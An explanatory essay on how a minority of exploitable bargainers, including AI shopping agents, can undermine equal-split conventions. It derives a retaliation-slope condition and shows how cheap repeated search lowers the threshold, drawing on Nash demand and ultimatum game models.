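# How a minority of exploitable agents can destabilize fairness conventions in a population

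## Bargaining games, fair conventions and exploitable agents

In a population with a fairness convention, nearly everyone who bargains over a gain asks for half, expects the other side to do the same, and would do worse by asking for anything else. Economists and philosophers study such conventions with evolutionary game theory, which models how ways of bargaining spread or die out when people copy what has worked. Much of that work explains how equal division gets started, but researchers can use the same methods to study what breaks it.

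Suppose that sellers of used bicycles customarily split the gains evenly with their buyers. If a seller would accept $40 and a buyer would pay up to $80, they have $40 to share, which game theorists call the pie, and they settle on a price of $60. A seller who held out for $76 would lose the sale, because buyers know the custom and would walk away. Then some buyers start sending software agents that accept almost any price below their owner's limit. Selling to one of these agents at $76 gives the seller a gain of $36 instead of $20. But the seller can't tell agents from ordinary buyers, so he has to ask everyone the same price. Asking $76 is worthwhile only if agents are common enough for the extra gain from them to exceed the loss from ordinary buyers. The even split therefore survives only if the seller's average gain from ordinary buyers falls steeply enough as the price rises above the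 fair one. The rate of this fall is the retaliation slope.

Software already bargains over real goods. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which the company's Claude models traded the belongings of 69 employees without human intervention. In two of the four parallel runs, each participant had an even chance of being represented by Opus 4.5 or a weaker model, Haiku 4.5. Opus sellers got $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, though some of that gap may reflect different items changing hands. For items that sold at least twice, Anthropic estimated that an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer, where the median price was $12. These price differences show that some agents bargain worse than others, but because the total gain from each trade is unknown, they don't show how far below half of the gain any of them would go. *The Automated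 but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also found large differences between models in the deals they got for their users. Some shops accept such agents and others, including Amazon, block them, according to Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026).

### Two bargaining games

In the Nash demand game, two players each demand a share of a pie without knowing the other's demand. If the demands add up to no more than the whole pie, each player gets what it demanded. Otherwise, both get nothing. The payoffs for a pie of 1 and three possible demands are as follows, with the row player's listed first.

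| | Partner demands 0.4 | Partner demands 0.5 | Partner demands 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand 0.4 | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| Demand 0.5 | 0.5, 0.4 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |
| Demand 0.6 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

O'Connor (2022) notes in *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair* that researchers have used the game to think about trade agreements between countries, sharecropping contracts and the division of housework. Each case allows many possible divisions, some better for one side and some for the other, and if either side demands too much, there can be nothing left to divide.

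In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a split, and a responder either accepts it or leaves both players with nothing. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small version in which the proposer offers either 0.5 or 0.1, and the responder either insists on 0.5 or accepts as little as 0.1. Payoff pairs list the proposer's payoff first.

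| | Responder insists on 0.5 | Responder settles for 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer offers 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Proposer offers 0.1 | 0, 0 | 0.9, 0.1 |

Any take-it-or-leave-it offer, such as a price tag in a shop or a final salary offer, resembles this game. Song and colleagues have in mind lasting roles such as employer and employee. The bicycle seller with one price for everybody is a proposer, and the buyer's software is a responder. The responder sees the offer before answering, whereas players in the demand game make their demands without seeing each other's.

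### Why the equal split needs a population

In the demand game, every exact division of the pie is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing their demand alone. For instance, if one player demands 0.9 and the other 0.1, the second player gets less by asking for less, and gets nothing by asking for more because the demands then exceed the pie. The same reasoning applies to the player with 0.9 and to any other exact division, so the equal division is only one equilibrium among many.

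Cleverness does not help the players choose. Alexander and Skyrms (1999), in *Bargaining with Neighbors*, give the example of Jack, who demands 90% because he thinks Jill will demand 10%, and Jill, who demands 75% because she expects Jack to demand 25%. Each has a consistent story about the other's reasoning, and both go home with nothing. Yet when experimenters have people play the plain symmetric game, Alexander and Skyrms report, the players always split equally. (With marked differences between the players, they do not always.)

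The ultimatum game has just as many equilibria. If a responder will take no less than some share, the proposer does best to offer exactly that share, and the responder can't earn more from that proposer by changing the threshold. But theory favours the equilibrium in which the proposer offers next to nothing, knowing that a responder who cares only about money should take any positive offer. People often behave differently. Song and colleagues, reviewing earlier experiments, note that responders turn down unfair splits and that proposers make generous offers to avoid refusal.

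A convention picks out one equilibrium from the many possible ones. *The Economics of Convention* (Young, 1996) defines a convention as behaviour that is "customary, expected and self-enforcing". The idea goes back to the philosopher David Lewis's 1969 account, which *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes as arguably still the received view in philosophy. On that account, conventions are arbitrary in the sense that they could have been otherwise, as with groups that bow instead of shaking hands.

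Equal division is a less arbitrary convention than a greeting. If any two members of a population may meet, and nothing marks one of them as the party who gets more, then a demand that everyone makes has to be compatible with itself. Two demands of 0.6 exceed the pie and two demands of 0.4 waste a fifth of it, so only a demand of half divides the pie fully. A lone newcomer who demands 0.6 among people who demand half gets nothing, and a second such newcomer does not help, since the two of them cannot agree either. A demand of 0.6 succeeds only against someone who asks for 0.4 or less.

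### Copying what pays

To see how such demands rise and fall, Skyrms and others used the replicator dynamics, a model of imitation in a very large population whose members meet at random. Write $p_i$ for the share of the population that uses strategy $i$, $W_i$ for what that strategy earns on average against the present mix, and $\bar W$ for the average over everybody. The share one round later is

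$$p_i' = p_i\,\frac{W_i}{\bar W}.$$

Under the replicator dynamics, a strategy that earns a tenth more than the average increases its share of the population by a tenth. Nobody has to reason about the game for this to happen. Suppose each bargainer looks at one other person at random and, if that person earned more, copies their strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. The economist Karl Schlag showed that this rule yields the replicator dynamics, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002). Copying alone cannot introduce a strategy that nobody uses, so a population in which everyone demands half will stay that way until another strategy arrives from outside.

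A population can also settle on demands other than half. In Skyrms's best-known example, two thirds of the population demand 40% and one third demand 60%. The modest bargainers always get 40%, since their demand is compatible with both. The greedy ones get 60% when they meet a modest partner, which happens two times in three, and nothing when they meet each other, so they also average 2/3 × 60% = 40%. Because both earn the same, neither spreads at the other's expense. If the greedy grow beyond a third of the population, they meet each other more often and their average falls below 40%, so their share shrinks again. O'Connor calls this sort of outcome "fractious". It is also wasteful, because each side averages 40% and so, on average, a fifth of the pie goes to nobody.

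Fair bargainers cannot easily restore fairness in this population of greedy and modest bargainers. Someone who demands half gets 0.5 from the modest two thirds and nothing from the greedy third, an average of 0.33, while everyone else earns 0.4. To earn more than 0.4, a fair bargainer needs compatible partners in more than four fifths of encounters. Modest bargainers make up only two thirds of the population, so more than 13% must be fair bargainers. Alexander and Skyrms calculate that in a population of 10,000, 1,334 greedy bargainers would have to try demanding half at the same time. Random experiments will eventually produce such a switch, and in a model by the economist Peyton Young the population then spends nearly all its time at the equal split, but the wait may be extremely long.

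To measure how large these traps are, Alexander and Skyrms simulated players dividing ten dimes under the replicator dynamics, from 100,000 randomly chosen starting mixes. The population reached the equal split in 62,209 runs, or about 62%. It reached the four-six mix in 27,469 runs and the three-seven mix in 8,801, and more lopsided mixes were rare. With larger or smaller coins, the population reached the equal split in between 57% and 63% of runs. These figures treat every starting mix as equally likely, but no one knows how real populations start. They therefore measure the share of possible starting mixes that lead to fairness, not the chance that a given society becomes fair.

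Fair bargaining is more likely to spread when bargainers tend to meet their own type, which modellers call positive correlation, because fair bargainers do well with each other and greedy ones do badly. For a rough calculation, assume that every bargainer meets its own type with probability $r$ and otherwise draws a partner at random. A population of modest and greedy bargainers still settles where the greedy meet a modest partner in two thirds of their encounters, since they then average 0.4, the same as the modest. A rare fair newcomer gets 0.5 in the two thirds of its encounters that are with modest partners, and also in the fraction $r$ that are with other fair bargainers. Its average is 0.5 × (2/3 + $r$), which exceeds 0.4 once $r$ is above 2/15, or about 13%. Above that level, a few fair bargainers are enough to start the collapse of the mix, which a single one could not upset under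 random meeting.

Living next to each other produces such sorting without any planning. Alexander and Skyrms put 10,000 bargainers on a square grid, had each bargain with its eight neighbours, and let each copy the most successful of them. Equal division took over in more than 99.5% of trials, in about 16 rounds on average, whereas the replicator dynamics took 46 to settle. When they kept the copying rule but gave everyone new random partners each round, equal division won in only 6,833 of 10,000 trials. The higher success rate was therefore due to the fixed neighbourhoods, not the copying rule. *The (spatial) evolution of the equal split* (1999) likewise reports that equal division wins about 62% of the time under the plain replicator dynamics, and more often once the modeller adds correlation. An online marketplace that pairs strangers across a continent is more like random meeting than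 like the grid, so there is less reason to count on this protection there.

Sorting by visible groups can have the opposite effect. O'Connor explains that if bargainers can see which of two groups a partner belongs to, they may settle into a stable convention in which one group always demands a lot and the other always demands a little. The discussion of a single population so far assumes that nobody can tell partners apart in advance.

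### Two kinds of exploitable agent

An exploitable agent accepts less than its fair share while the other side gets more than its fair share. Both conditions are needed, because two bargainers who each demand 40% leave 20% unclaimed, but neither exploits the other.

One kind of exploitable agent always asks for little, like the modest bargainers in Skyrms's example. An agent that always demands 40% earns 0.4 among fair partners, while they earn 0.5, so it soon dies out as others copy the more successful strategy. If such agents start as a tenth of the population and everyone else demands half, their share falls to about 1.2% after ten rounds of the replicator dynamics. Partners can exploit them only up to a point. A partner who demands 70% gets nothing, because the two demands add up to more than 100%.

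The other kind of exploitable agent asks for half but accepts less when pressed. It can't exist in the demand game, where neither player can react to the other's demand, but in the ultimatum game it is the responder who would accept 0.1. This agent is hard to notice because, as the top row of the ultimatum table shows, it earns 0.5 as long as every proposer offers half, exactly what the strict responder earns. Copying therefore doesn't favor either responder, and the exploitable agent's numbers can drift upwards by chance while every recorded deal looks fair.

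This weakens a well-known result. Alexander and Skyrms note that, among fixed demands, demanding half is the only evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that once everybody uses it, no small group of newcomers can do as well. But a newcomer that asks for half and gives way under pressure does exactly as well as the fair agents, both against them and against its own kind. The convention then holds only while nobody presses for more.

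Every bargaining strategy discussed so far has had to do well to persist, but a strategy built into deployed software does not, at least not directly. A company decides how its agent bargains, sales and default settings determine how many copies are in the market, and the losses fall on the people for whom the agents bargain. In Song and colleagues' model, human players copy successful strategies while AI agents keep the strategy they started with. Cimpeanu and Stewart (2023), in *Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents*, do the same and make the share of a person's encounters that are with software a separate parameter. Both papers study agents meant to make people fairer, but the same modelling approach applies to soft agents.

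The key quantity is the exploitable share, $e$, the fraction of encounters in which the partner is an exploitable agent. It depends on how often these agents bargain as well as how many there are. In the main simulations by Cimpeanu and Stewart, there are 100 people, and a tenth of each person's encounters are with software. This requires 11 artificial agents, so that each person has 99 human partners and 11 artificial ones. If each of those 11 agents bargained ten times as often as a person does, the share would be 110 out of 209, or 53%.

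Users might abandon an agent that loses them money, and the share of exploitable agents would then depend on their payoffs. Evidence from Anthropic suggests this correction could be slow. On a seven-point scale with balance at 4, participants rated the fairness of deals at 4.05 for the stronger model and 4.06 for the weaker one. Of the 28 people who had the stronger model in one mixed run and the weaker model in the other, 17 preferred their results with the stronger model and 11 preferred those with the weaker one. The experiment lasted one week and involved a company's own volunteers and small sums, so people who lost more for longer might well notice.

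Suppose that in the demand game a fixed fraction $e$ of encounters are with agents that always demand 40%, and that everyone else demands half. A bargainer who switches to demanding 60% earns 0.6$e$ on average, because that demand always fails with fair partners, while those who stay at half earn 0.5. Switching is therefore better only when $e$ is above five sixths, so the convention looks very hard to break. The threshold is this high because a demand even slightly above half earns nothing from fair partners. If ordinary bargainers instead accept a 60% demand four times in five, the bargainer who makes it earns 0.6 × ($e$ + 0.8(1 − $e$)), which exceeds 0.5 once $e$ is above one sixth.

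## How to calculate the retaliation a fair convention needs

The previous calculation starts from how often ordinary bargainers accept a greedy demand and finds the share of exploitable agents at which that demand does better than a fair one. To check whether a convention is safe, we reverse the calculation, starting from the share of exploitable agents and finding how much a greedy bargainer must lose when dealing with everyone else.

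### Yudkowsky's proposal

The question grew out of Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), which uses four rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma as an example. In each round, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The players are programs that can read each other's source code, so each can work out what the other will agree to.

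If both cooperate in every round, the result is (12, 12). If they reach no agreement, they defect in every round and get (8, 8). Suppose one of them, the demander, will cooperate in only three of the four rounds and wants the other, the responder, to cooperate in all four. With the responder's payoff written first, that bargain is worth (9, 14), which gives the responder one point more than no agreement. Yudkowsky nevertheless considers it obvious that the responder should refuse, because other programs that read the code of a responder who accepts (9, 14) would never offer it anything better.

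Refusing everything except (12, 12) can prevent agreement, however, if the demander honestly believes that (11, 13) is fair and is as indignant about (12, 12) as the responder is about (9, 14). The two players would then end up with (8, 8) over a difference of one point. Yudkowsky proposes that the responder accept an unfair bargain only if it also leaves the demander worse off than the fair one would. The responder still rejects (11, 13), which would give the demander more than the fair 12, but can accept (10, 11). Both players then do better than with no agreement. The demander gets 11 by insisting on 13 but would have got 12 by asking for the fair outcome, so nobody has a reason to fake a belief that (11, 13) is fair.

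To find such a bargain, each player would list outcomes, starting at its own fair point and getting worse for both sides, such as (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98). The two would settle where their lists meet. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) later formalised the idea by giving every player a "fair set", the outcomes in which that player does not feel exploited.

In a comment under the post, Yudkowsky considered a population in which most agents insist on the fair point and a few would accept a worse one. The demander's payoff must then fall steeply enough below the fair point that the chance of meeting one of these few does not make a skewed demand worthwhile. Yudkowsky argued that if skewed demands don't lower the demander's payoff against the majority, a single exploitable agent gives everybody a reason to make them, and two agents with skewed demands destroy a great deal of value whenever they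 meet. He did not say how steep the fall must be, but a few lines of algebra are enough to calculate it.

### The slope condition

Take a pie of 1 and a bargainer who asks for half plus an excess $d$. In a fraction $e$ of encounters the partner is exploitable, and the bargainer gets $\tfrac12 + d$. All other partners are retaliators, who accept fair terms and refuse unfair ones at least some of the time. Against them the bargainer averages $\tfrac12 - sd$, where $s$ is the retaliation slope, the average loss for each unit of excess demand. Over all encounters, the greedy demand earns

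$$e\left(\tfrac12 + d\right) + (1-e)\left(\tfrac12 - sd\right) = \tfrac12 + d\,\bigl[e - (1-e)s\bigr].$$

A bargainer who asks for half gets half from everybody. Greed therefore fails to pay as long as the square bracket is not positive, which means

$$s \ge \frac{e}{1-e}.$$

The right-hand side is the odds of meeting an exploitable partner. With one exploitable agent for every nine retaliators, a demander can gain $d$ once for every nine times it loses $sd$, so each loss has to be at least a ninth of the gain.

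| Exploitable share $e$ | Slope needed | Average loss that retaliators must impose for asking $10 too much |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | $0.10 |
| 10% | 0.11 | $1.11 |
| 25% | 0.33 | $3.33 |
| 50% | 1 | $10.00 |

The size of the excess cancels out because the gain and the loss are both proportional to it. Real retaliators may not punish in proportion to the excess. The condition then has to hold separately for each demand, since one profitable demand is enough to upset the convention.

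If the slope is zero, any share of exploitable agents, however small, makes greed more profitable than fairness. Suppose the bicycle seller's ordinary buyers accept the $76 price five times in nine. He gains $36 from each sale at that price, so he averages $20 per encounter with these buyers, the same as at the fair price. If one buyer in a thousand is a software agent that always accepts, asking $76 earns him an extra 1.6 cents per encounter. That is too little for anyone to notice, but under the replicator dynamics sellers who ask $76 would still multiply, doubling about every 870 rounds while they are rare.

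The resulting losses can be far larger than the incentive that causes them. One participant in the 2013 discussion proposed that each player should receive what the other considers that player's fair share, so asking for more would not reduce the asker's own share. If a few exploitable agents then led everyone to claim 90%, everyone would concede only 10%, and two ordinary bargainers would each get 10% of the pie and waste the other 80%.

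The slope condition also lets us compare responses to the demander who wants (11, 13). Another commenter suggested accepting that demand with 80% probability and otherwise falling back on (8, 8). The demander then expects 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, exactly the fair payoff, and the responder expects 10.4, slightly more than under Yudkowsky's settlement.

| Response to a demand for (11, 13) | Responder gets | Demander gets | Slope | Greed pays once $e$ exceeds |
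|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 11 | 13 | −1 | Pays at any $e$ |
| Accept with 80% probability | 10.4 | 12 | 0 | 0% |
| Settle for (10, 11) | 10 | 11 | 1 | 50% |
| Refuse and get (8, 8) | 8 | 8 | 4 | 80% |

Without exploitable agents, the commenter's rule looks better than Yudkowsky's settlement, since it leaves more for both sides and still gives the demander no reward for being greedy. But if even 1% of agents accept (11, 13) outright, the demander's average rises to 12.01. To withstand 10% exploitable agents, the responder would have to lower the 80% to just under 78%.

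Each of these comparisons is between two of the demander's own payoffs, so nobody has to compare the demander's satisfaction with the responder's. Yudkowsky concedes that there is no standard scale for doing that. The comparisons still need a fair point to start from, and Yudkowsky openly assumes a "magical" definition of it. When the two sides are dividing money and nothing distinguishes them, half is the obvious candidate.

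### From slopes to refusal rates

A responder in the ultimatum game can only accept or reject an offer, so imposing a modest average loss means rejecting some of the time. Yudkowsky later worked out such a rule in a novel, for a pie of 12. When someone proposes to keep 7, the responder accepts with a probability just under 6/7, so the proposer expects slightly less than 7 × 6/7 = 6, the fair half. *Probabilistic Negotiation* presents the same rule for a pie of 10, where a responder accepts a 6:4 split with a probability just under 5/6 and a 7:3 split with a probability a little further below 5/7. The aim is to make unfair offers unprofitable without destroying everything the proposer stood to gain, because the offer may have been an honest mistake.

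The 6/7 rule assumes that everyone uses it. Write $p(x)$ for the probability that a retaliator accepts a demand of $x$. A demander gets $x$ from every exploitable agent and averages $x\,p(x)$ against retaliators, so greed does not pay as long as

$$e\,x + (1-e)\,x\,p(x) \le \tfrac12, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p(x) \le \frac{\tfrac12 - e\,x}{(1-e)\,x}.$$

If 10% of the population is exploitable, retaliators can accept a demand of 7 out of 12 at a rate of at most (6 − 0.7) / (0.9 × 7) = 5.3/6.3, or about 0.84. Above that rate, the demand earns more on average than the fair split of 6. The same calculation gives the highest acceptance rates for other demands.

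| Demand out of 12 | $e$ = 0 | $e$ = 10% | $e$ = 25% | $e$ = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| 12 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0 |

At these acceptance rates, greedy and fair bargainers earn the same, so a cautious retaliator accepts slightly less often. Small demands require little extra refusal. When a quarter of all partners are exploitable, retaliators can still accept a demand of 7 four times in five. Large demands require more extra refusal, because a greedy bargainer gains much more from an exploitable agent who gives up everything.

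An individual retaliator doesn't have to choose at random. If 84% of retaliators always accepted a demand of 7 and the rest always refused it, a demander meeting them at random would fare the same as if each retaliator accepted 84% of the time. (Those who always accepted would then be exploitable agents themselves.) The demander's average payoff from a given demand depends on the acceptance rate over all partners, and the condition is that this rate must not exceed $1/(2x)$. The limit is 83% for a demand of 60% and 56% for a demand of 90%. An observer who knows how often people accept each demand can therefore check a convention without sorting anyone into types.

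Rules written with no exploitable agents in mind can have a very small margin. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* suggests that a responder who gets an offer of $q$ dollars out of $10, with $q$ below 5, might accept with probability

$$p = \left(\frac{5}{10-q}\right)^{1.01}.$$

With an exponent of exactly 1, the proposer would expect $5 from every unfair offer, so the punishment comes entirely from the extra 0.01. A proposer who tries to keep $6 expects about a cent less than $5, and one who tries to keep $9 expects about three cents less. Dividing that three-cent loss by the extra $4 demanded gives a slope of about 0.007. A proposer who tries to keep $9 therefore expects more than $5 once more than about 0.7% of responders accept anything. To withstand a 10% share of such responders at every possible demand, the exponent would have to be about 1.17, and for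 a 25% share about 1.59.

Yudkowsky's *Ultimatum Game* (2016) presents its formula as an informal example and includes a case with "doves", agents who are likely to accept low offers. Most responders accept $3 out of $10 with 70% probability, so offering them $3 earns the proposer $4.90 on average. Doves accept it with 90% probability, which raises the average to $6.30. If more than one agent in 14 is a dove, offering $3 earns the proposer more than offering $5.

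The slope condition gives the same answer once it is adjusted for the doves' refusals. Against most responders, the proposer loses $0.10 by asking for $2 too much, a slope of 0.05. If doves always accepted, greed would pay once their share, $e$, passed 0.05/1.05, or one in 21. But doves refuse one time in ten, so the proposer gains only $1.30 instead of $2 from meeting one. Greed then breaks even when $1.30 × $e$ equals $0.10 × (1 − $e$), which gives one in 14. Exploitable agents who sometimes refuse threaten the convention less, and the threat shrinks as their refusals take away more of the demander's extra gain.

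### The limits of refusal

Retaliators can't accept a demand less often than never. If they practise total refusal, turning down everything above half, a greedy demander earns $x$ from exploitable agents and nothing from anyone else. That pays as soon as $ex$ is more than one half, so even the harshest retaliation fails once

$$e > \frac{1}{2x}.$$

For a demand of 60%, the ceiling is 5/6, the same as for fixed demands in the demand game. The ceiling falls as the demand rises. The bicycle seller who asks $76 wants 90% of the gain, and total refusal stops deterring him when more than 5/9 of his buyers are exploitable. For a demand of the whole pie, the ceiling is 1/2, which the economist Tore Ellingsen also found in an evolutionary model of bargaining.

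Since nobody can demand more than the whole pie, the ceiling never falls below one half. Under random one-shot matching, a minority of exploitable agents can therefore upset a fair convention only if the retaliators retaliate too weakly. In the earlier example of a 60% demand, an exploitable share of one sixth was enough because ordinary bargainers accepted the demand 80% of the time. If they had accepted it 70% of the time, the exploitable share would have had to exceed 44%.

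Retaliators also don't need to refuse every unfair demand to hold out against an exploitable minority. A slope of 1 is enough, meaning that a demander who asks for a dollar too much loses a dollar on average against retaliators. As long as fewer than half of partners are exploitable, the odds of meeting one are below 1. In the ultimatum game, retaliators produce this slope by accepting a demand of $x$ with probability $(1-x)/x$: two times in three for a 60% demand, three times in seven for a 70% demand, and one time in nine for a 90% demand. The demander then expects $x \times (1-x)/x = 1-x$ from a retaliator, which equals the share the demander offered.

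Based on acceptance rates in experiments, Yudkowsky suggests that human responders may already follow a similar rule, giving the proposer, on average, roughly as much as the proposer tried to give them. This is speculative, but we can use the acceptance rates directly in the slope condition.

### How steeply people refuse

Yudkowsky took the acceptance rates in the table below from a published experiment with $10 to divide. A few equal offers were refused, so the slopes measure the proposer's loss relative to the $4.80 that an equal offer earned on average. The last column gives the share of additional agents, all accepting every offer, that would make each demand more profitable than an equal offer.

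| Proposer keeps | Responders accept | Proposer's average | Slope | Greed pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 96% | $4.80 | | |
| $6 | 79% | $4.74 | 0.06 | 6% |
| $7 | 45% | $3.15 | 0.83 | 45% |
| $8 | 27% | $2.16 | 0.88 | 47% |
| $9 | 20% | $1.80 | 0.75 | 43% |

People's refusals therefore deter large demands much better than small ones. Keeping $7 or more would pay off only if a great many partners were exploitable. Keeping $6 costs the proposer only six cents on average, so it would become profitable if exploitable agents joined the population and made up about 6% of partners. On these figures, a fair convention among people would first give way to a mildly unfair split such as 60:40.

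*Moral Emotions and Social Economic Games in Paranoia* reports similar numbers from another group of responders, who accepted 99% of equal offers, 81% of offers of 40%, 58% of offers of 30%, 38% of offers of 20% and 27% of offers of 10%. By the same calculation, offering 40% earns more than offering half once the added share of exploitable agents exceeds about 6%. For the lower offers, the threshold is between 30% and 39%. The study varied whether the participant or the opponent had contributed more, and these rates are averages over those conditions, so half was not always the obvious fair share.

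The 6% figures are sensitive to small changes in the acceptance rate. If responders in the first experiment had accepted 80% of $4 offers instead of 79%, the proposer would have averaged $4.80 and the slope would have been zero. Among people who scored well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short quiz whose questions have tempting wrong answers, the acceptance rate was about 92%. Against them, keeping $6 earned an average of $5.52, more than an equal offer did, without any additional exploitable agents.

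Slopes also differ between societies. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, a chapter of an economics textbook, describes an experiment in which almost half of a group of Kenyan farmers rejected offers of 30%. A proposer who tried to keep 70% would have earned little more than 35% on average from them. That demand would earn more than an equal offer only if exploitable agents made up roughly 40% of partners.

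### What the calculation assumes

The calculation treats each encounter as a single bargain with a randomly drawn partner, in which a demander who is refused gets nothing. If the bicycle seller could go straight to another buyer, he would lose only a little time when refused, and far fewer exploitable agents would be enough to tempt him to raise his price. Random matching also means that he can't recognise exploitable agents in advance. If he could, he would ask them for $76 and everyone else for $60, and the retaliators would never have a chance to punish him.

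The slope condition applies while greedy bargainers are still rare. It leaves out what they earn from each other, which matters in the demand game because two greedy demands exceed the pie. It also holds the exploitable share fixed, but users may abandon agents that lose them money, and a single release of a popular product that turns out to be exploitable can push the share past the threshold.

Retaliators must be able to recognise an unfair demand. A buyer who doesn't know that the seller would accept $40 can't tell whether a price of $64 gives the seller 50% of the gain or 60%. A buyer who guesses will refuse some fair prices and accept some unfair ones. Both errors reduce the advantage of asking a fair price, the first by lowering what fair sellers earn and the second by raising what greedy sellers earn. Honest disagreement about what counts as fair causes a similar problem, because refusing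 more often to deter greed also destroys deals with people who meant well.

The demander also has to respond to average earnings. One commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* objects that the usual laboratory game allows no communication and gives players little knowledge of each other, so a proposer may never learn the responder's acceptance probabilities. Agents who copy higher-earning strategies don't need to know these probabilities, but they do need to see the difference in earnings. Suppose retaliators accept a demand of 7 out of 12 with 85% probability. The demander averages 5.95 instead of 6, and because each bargain yields either 7 or nothing, it would take about 10,000 bargains for the shortfall to reach twice its standard error. A slope this shallow deters a demander who can calculate the average, but bargainers who learn from a few dozen deals would hardly notice it. They would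 notice a slope of 1 far sooner. Bargainers who dislike risk are easier to deter, because a greedy demand makes their income both lower and less certain.

Some demanders may not respond to retaliation. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) points out that a bargainer has a reason to commit to a large demand first, in a way that the other side's decisions can't influence, and leave the other side to choose between giving in and getting nothing. A refusal rule can't change the demand of someone who has already committed this way. It can still make committed demanders less common in a population, because when the slope is steep enough they earn less than fair bargainers and fewer people copy them. But if a company ships software with a fixed greedy demand and keeps it on the market regardless of results, refusals will not remove it.

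Finally, the retaliators have to keep refusing even though it costs them money. A responder who turns down a 7:5 split gives up 5 to deprive the proposer of 7. The resulting drop in such offers benefits everyone who bargains in the population, including those who never refuse anything.

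## How searching for and recognising soft partners makes a small minority enough

The slope condition assumes a single encounter with a stranger. If a bicycle seller who asks $76 can try another buyer after a refusal, or can guess beforehand who will give in, greed may be profitable even when nearly all buyers would refuse.

### Trying another partner

Suppose that a demander who meets a refusal can move on to a new, randomly drawn partner, and that each delay shrinks the pie by a factor $\delta$. If $\delta$ is 0.95, moving on costs 5% of whatever there is to share. Retaliators practise total refusal, so a demand of $x$ succeeds only with exploitable agents, who are a fraction $e$ of partners. Write $V$ for what the demander can expect from searching until somebody accepts. With probability $e$ the demander gets $x$ at once, and otherwise the same search begins again with a smaller pie:

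$$V = e\,x + (1-e)\,\delta V, \qquad\text{so}\qquad V = \frac{e\,x}{1-(1-e)\,\delta}.$$

A bargainer who asks for half gets it from the first partner. Greed therefore pays once $V$ is more than one half, which rearranges to

$$e > \frac{1-\delta}{2x-\delta}.$$

If $\delta$ is zero, a second try is worthless and the threshold is $1/(2x)$, the ceiling for a single encounter. The threshold falls quickly as $\delta$ rises and delay reduces the value of a second try less.

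| $\delta$ | Demand of 60% | Demand of 90% | Demand of everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no second try) | 83% | 56% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 38% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 33% | 11% | 9.1% |
| 0.95 | 20% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| 0.99 | 4.8% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| 0.999 | 0.5% | 0.12% | 0.10% |

If the bicycle seller asks $76 and the buyer refuses, he loses $1 at a $\delta$ of 0.95, because he can still sell to the next buyer at the fair price and gain $19 instead of $20. If the buyer is exploitable, the seller earns an extra $16. Asking $76 is therefore worthwhile if he meets more than one exploitable agent for every 16 retaliators, or more than one buyer in 17 (5.9%).

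The seller doesn't have to search for long, either. The threshold is the same whether he tries $76 once and then goes back to $60 or holds out until somebody accepts. It is also the same if the buyer who refused $76 will take $60 a moment later, provided the haggling costs as much as finding someone new. So a retaliator who answers a greedy demand with a fair counteroffer imposes only the cost of the delay.

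When retaliators always refuse a 90% demand, the retaliation slope is 1.25 for a demander who has no other partner to turn to. At a $\delta$ of 0.95, the same refusals produce a slope of only 0.0625. Retaliators can't compensate by refusing more often, because they already refuse every demand above half.

Real people refuse less than that. In the $10 experiment described earlier, responders accepted one in five demands for $9, so demanding $9 earned clearly less than demanding $5 in a single encounter. But even without exploitable agents, a proposer who could keep trying new responders would earn more by asking for $9 than for $5 if each delay cost less than about a fifth of the pie.

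Yudkowsky added a warning to *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. When a responder checks that an unfair bargain leaves the demander worse off than the fair one, it must also count the demander's costs and other opportunities. His example is a buyer of paperclips who can go next door. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a paperclip is worth 20 cents to the buyer and the fair deal is 100 paperclips at 10 cents each, a gain of $10. When the buyer insists on a lower price, the seller offers only 50 paperclips, at 6 cents each. The buyer gains $7 from that deal, which is less than from the fair one. But if the shop next door makes the same offer, the buyer can accept both and get 100 paperclips, for a total gain of $14.

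### Why software makes the next attempt cheap

A person who tries again has to make another phone call or spend another afternoon. In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect AI agents to remove most of this effort. An agent can request and compare many quotes in parallel, and persist through repeated failures at a much lower marginal cost than a person can. Parallel requests matter most here, because an agent that approaches fifty partners at once waits no longer for the fiftieth answer than for the first. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (2026) gives the smaller example of automating a check that would otherwise take a phone call.

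When delay hardly matters, a flat cost per attempt is a better model than a shrinking pie. If each additional partner costs $c$ and the excess demand is worth $d$, demanding more is profitable once the odds of meeting an exploitable partner, $e/(1-e)$, exceed $c/d$. A bicycle seller seeking an extra $16 at 10 cents per attempt needs just over 0.6% of buyers to be exploitable. At one cent per attempt, 0.06% is enough. Smaller deals can also make this worthwhile. In Anthropic's employee market, Claude agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, or about $22 each. An agent that sought an extra $2 on a deal of that size, at one cent per attempt, would profit if one partner in 200 gave in.

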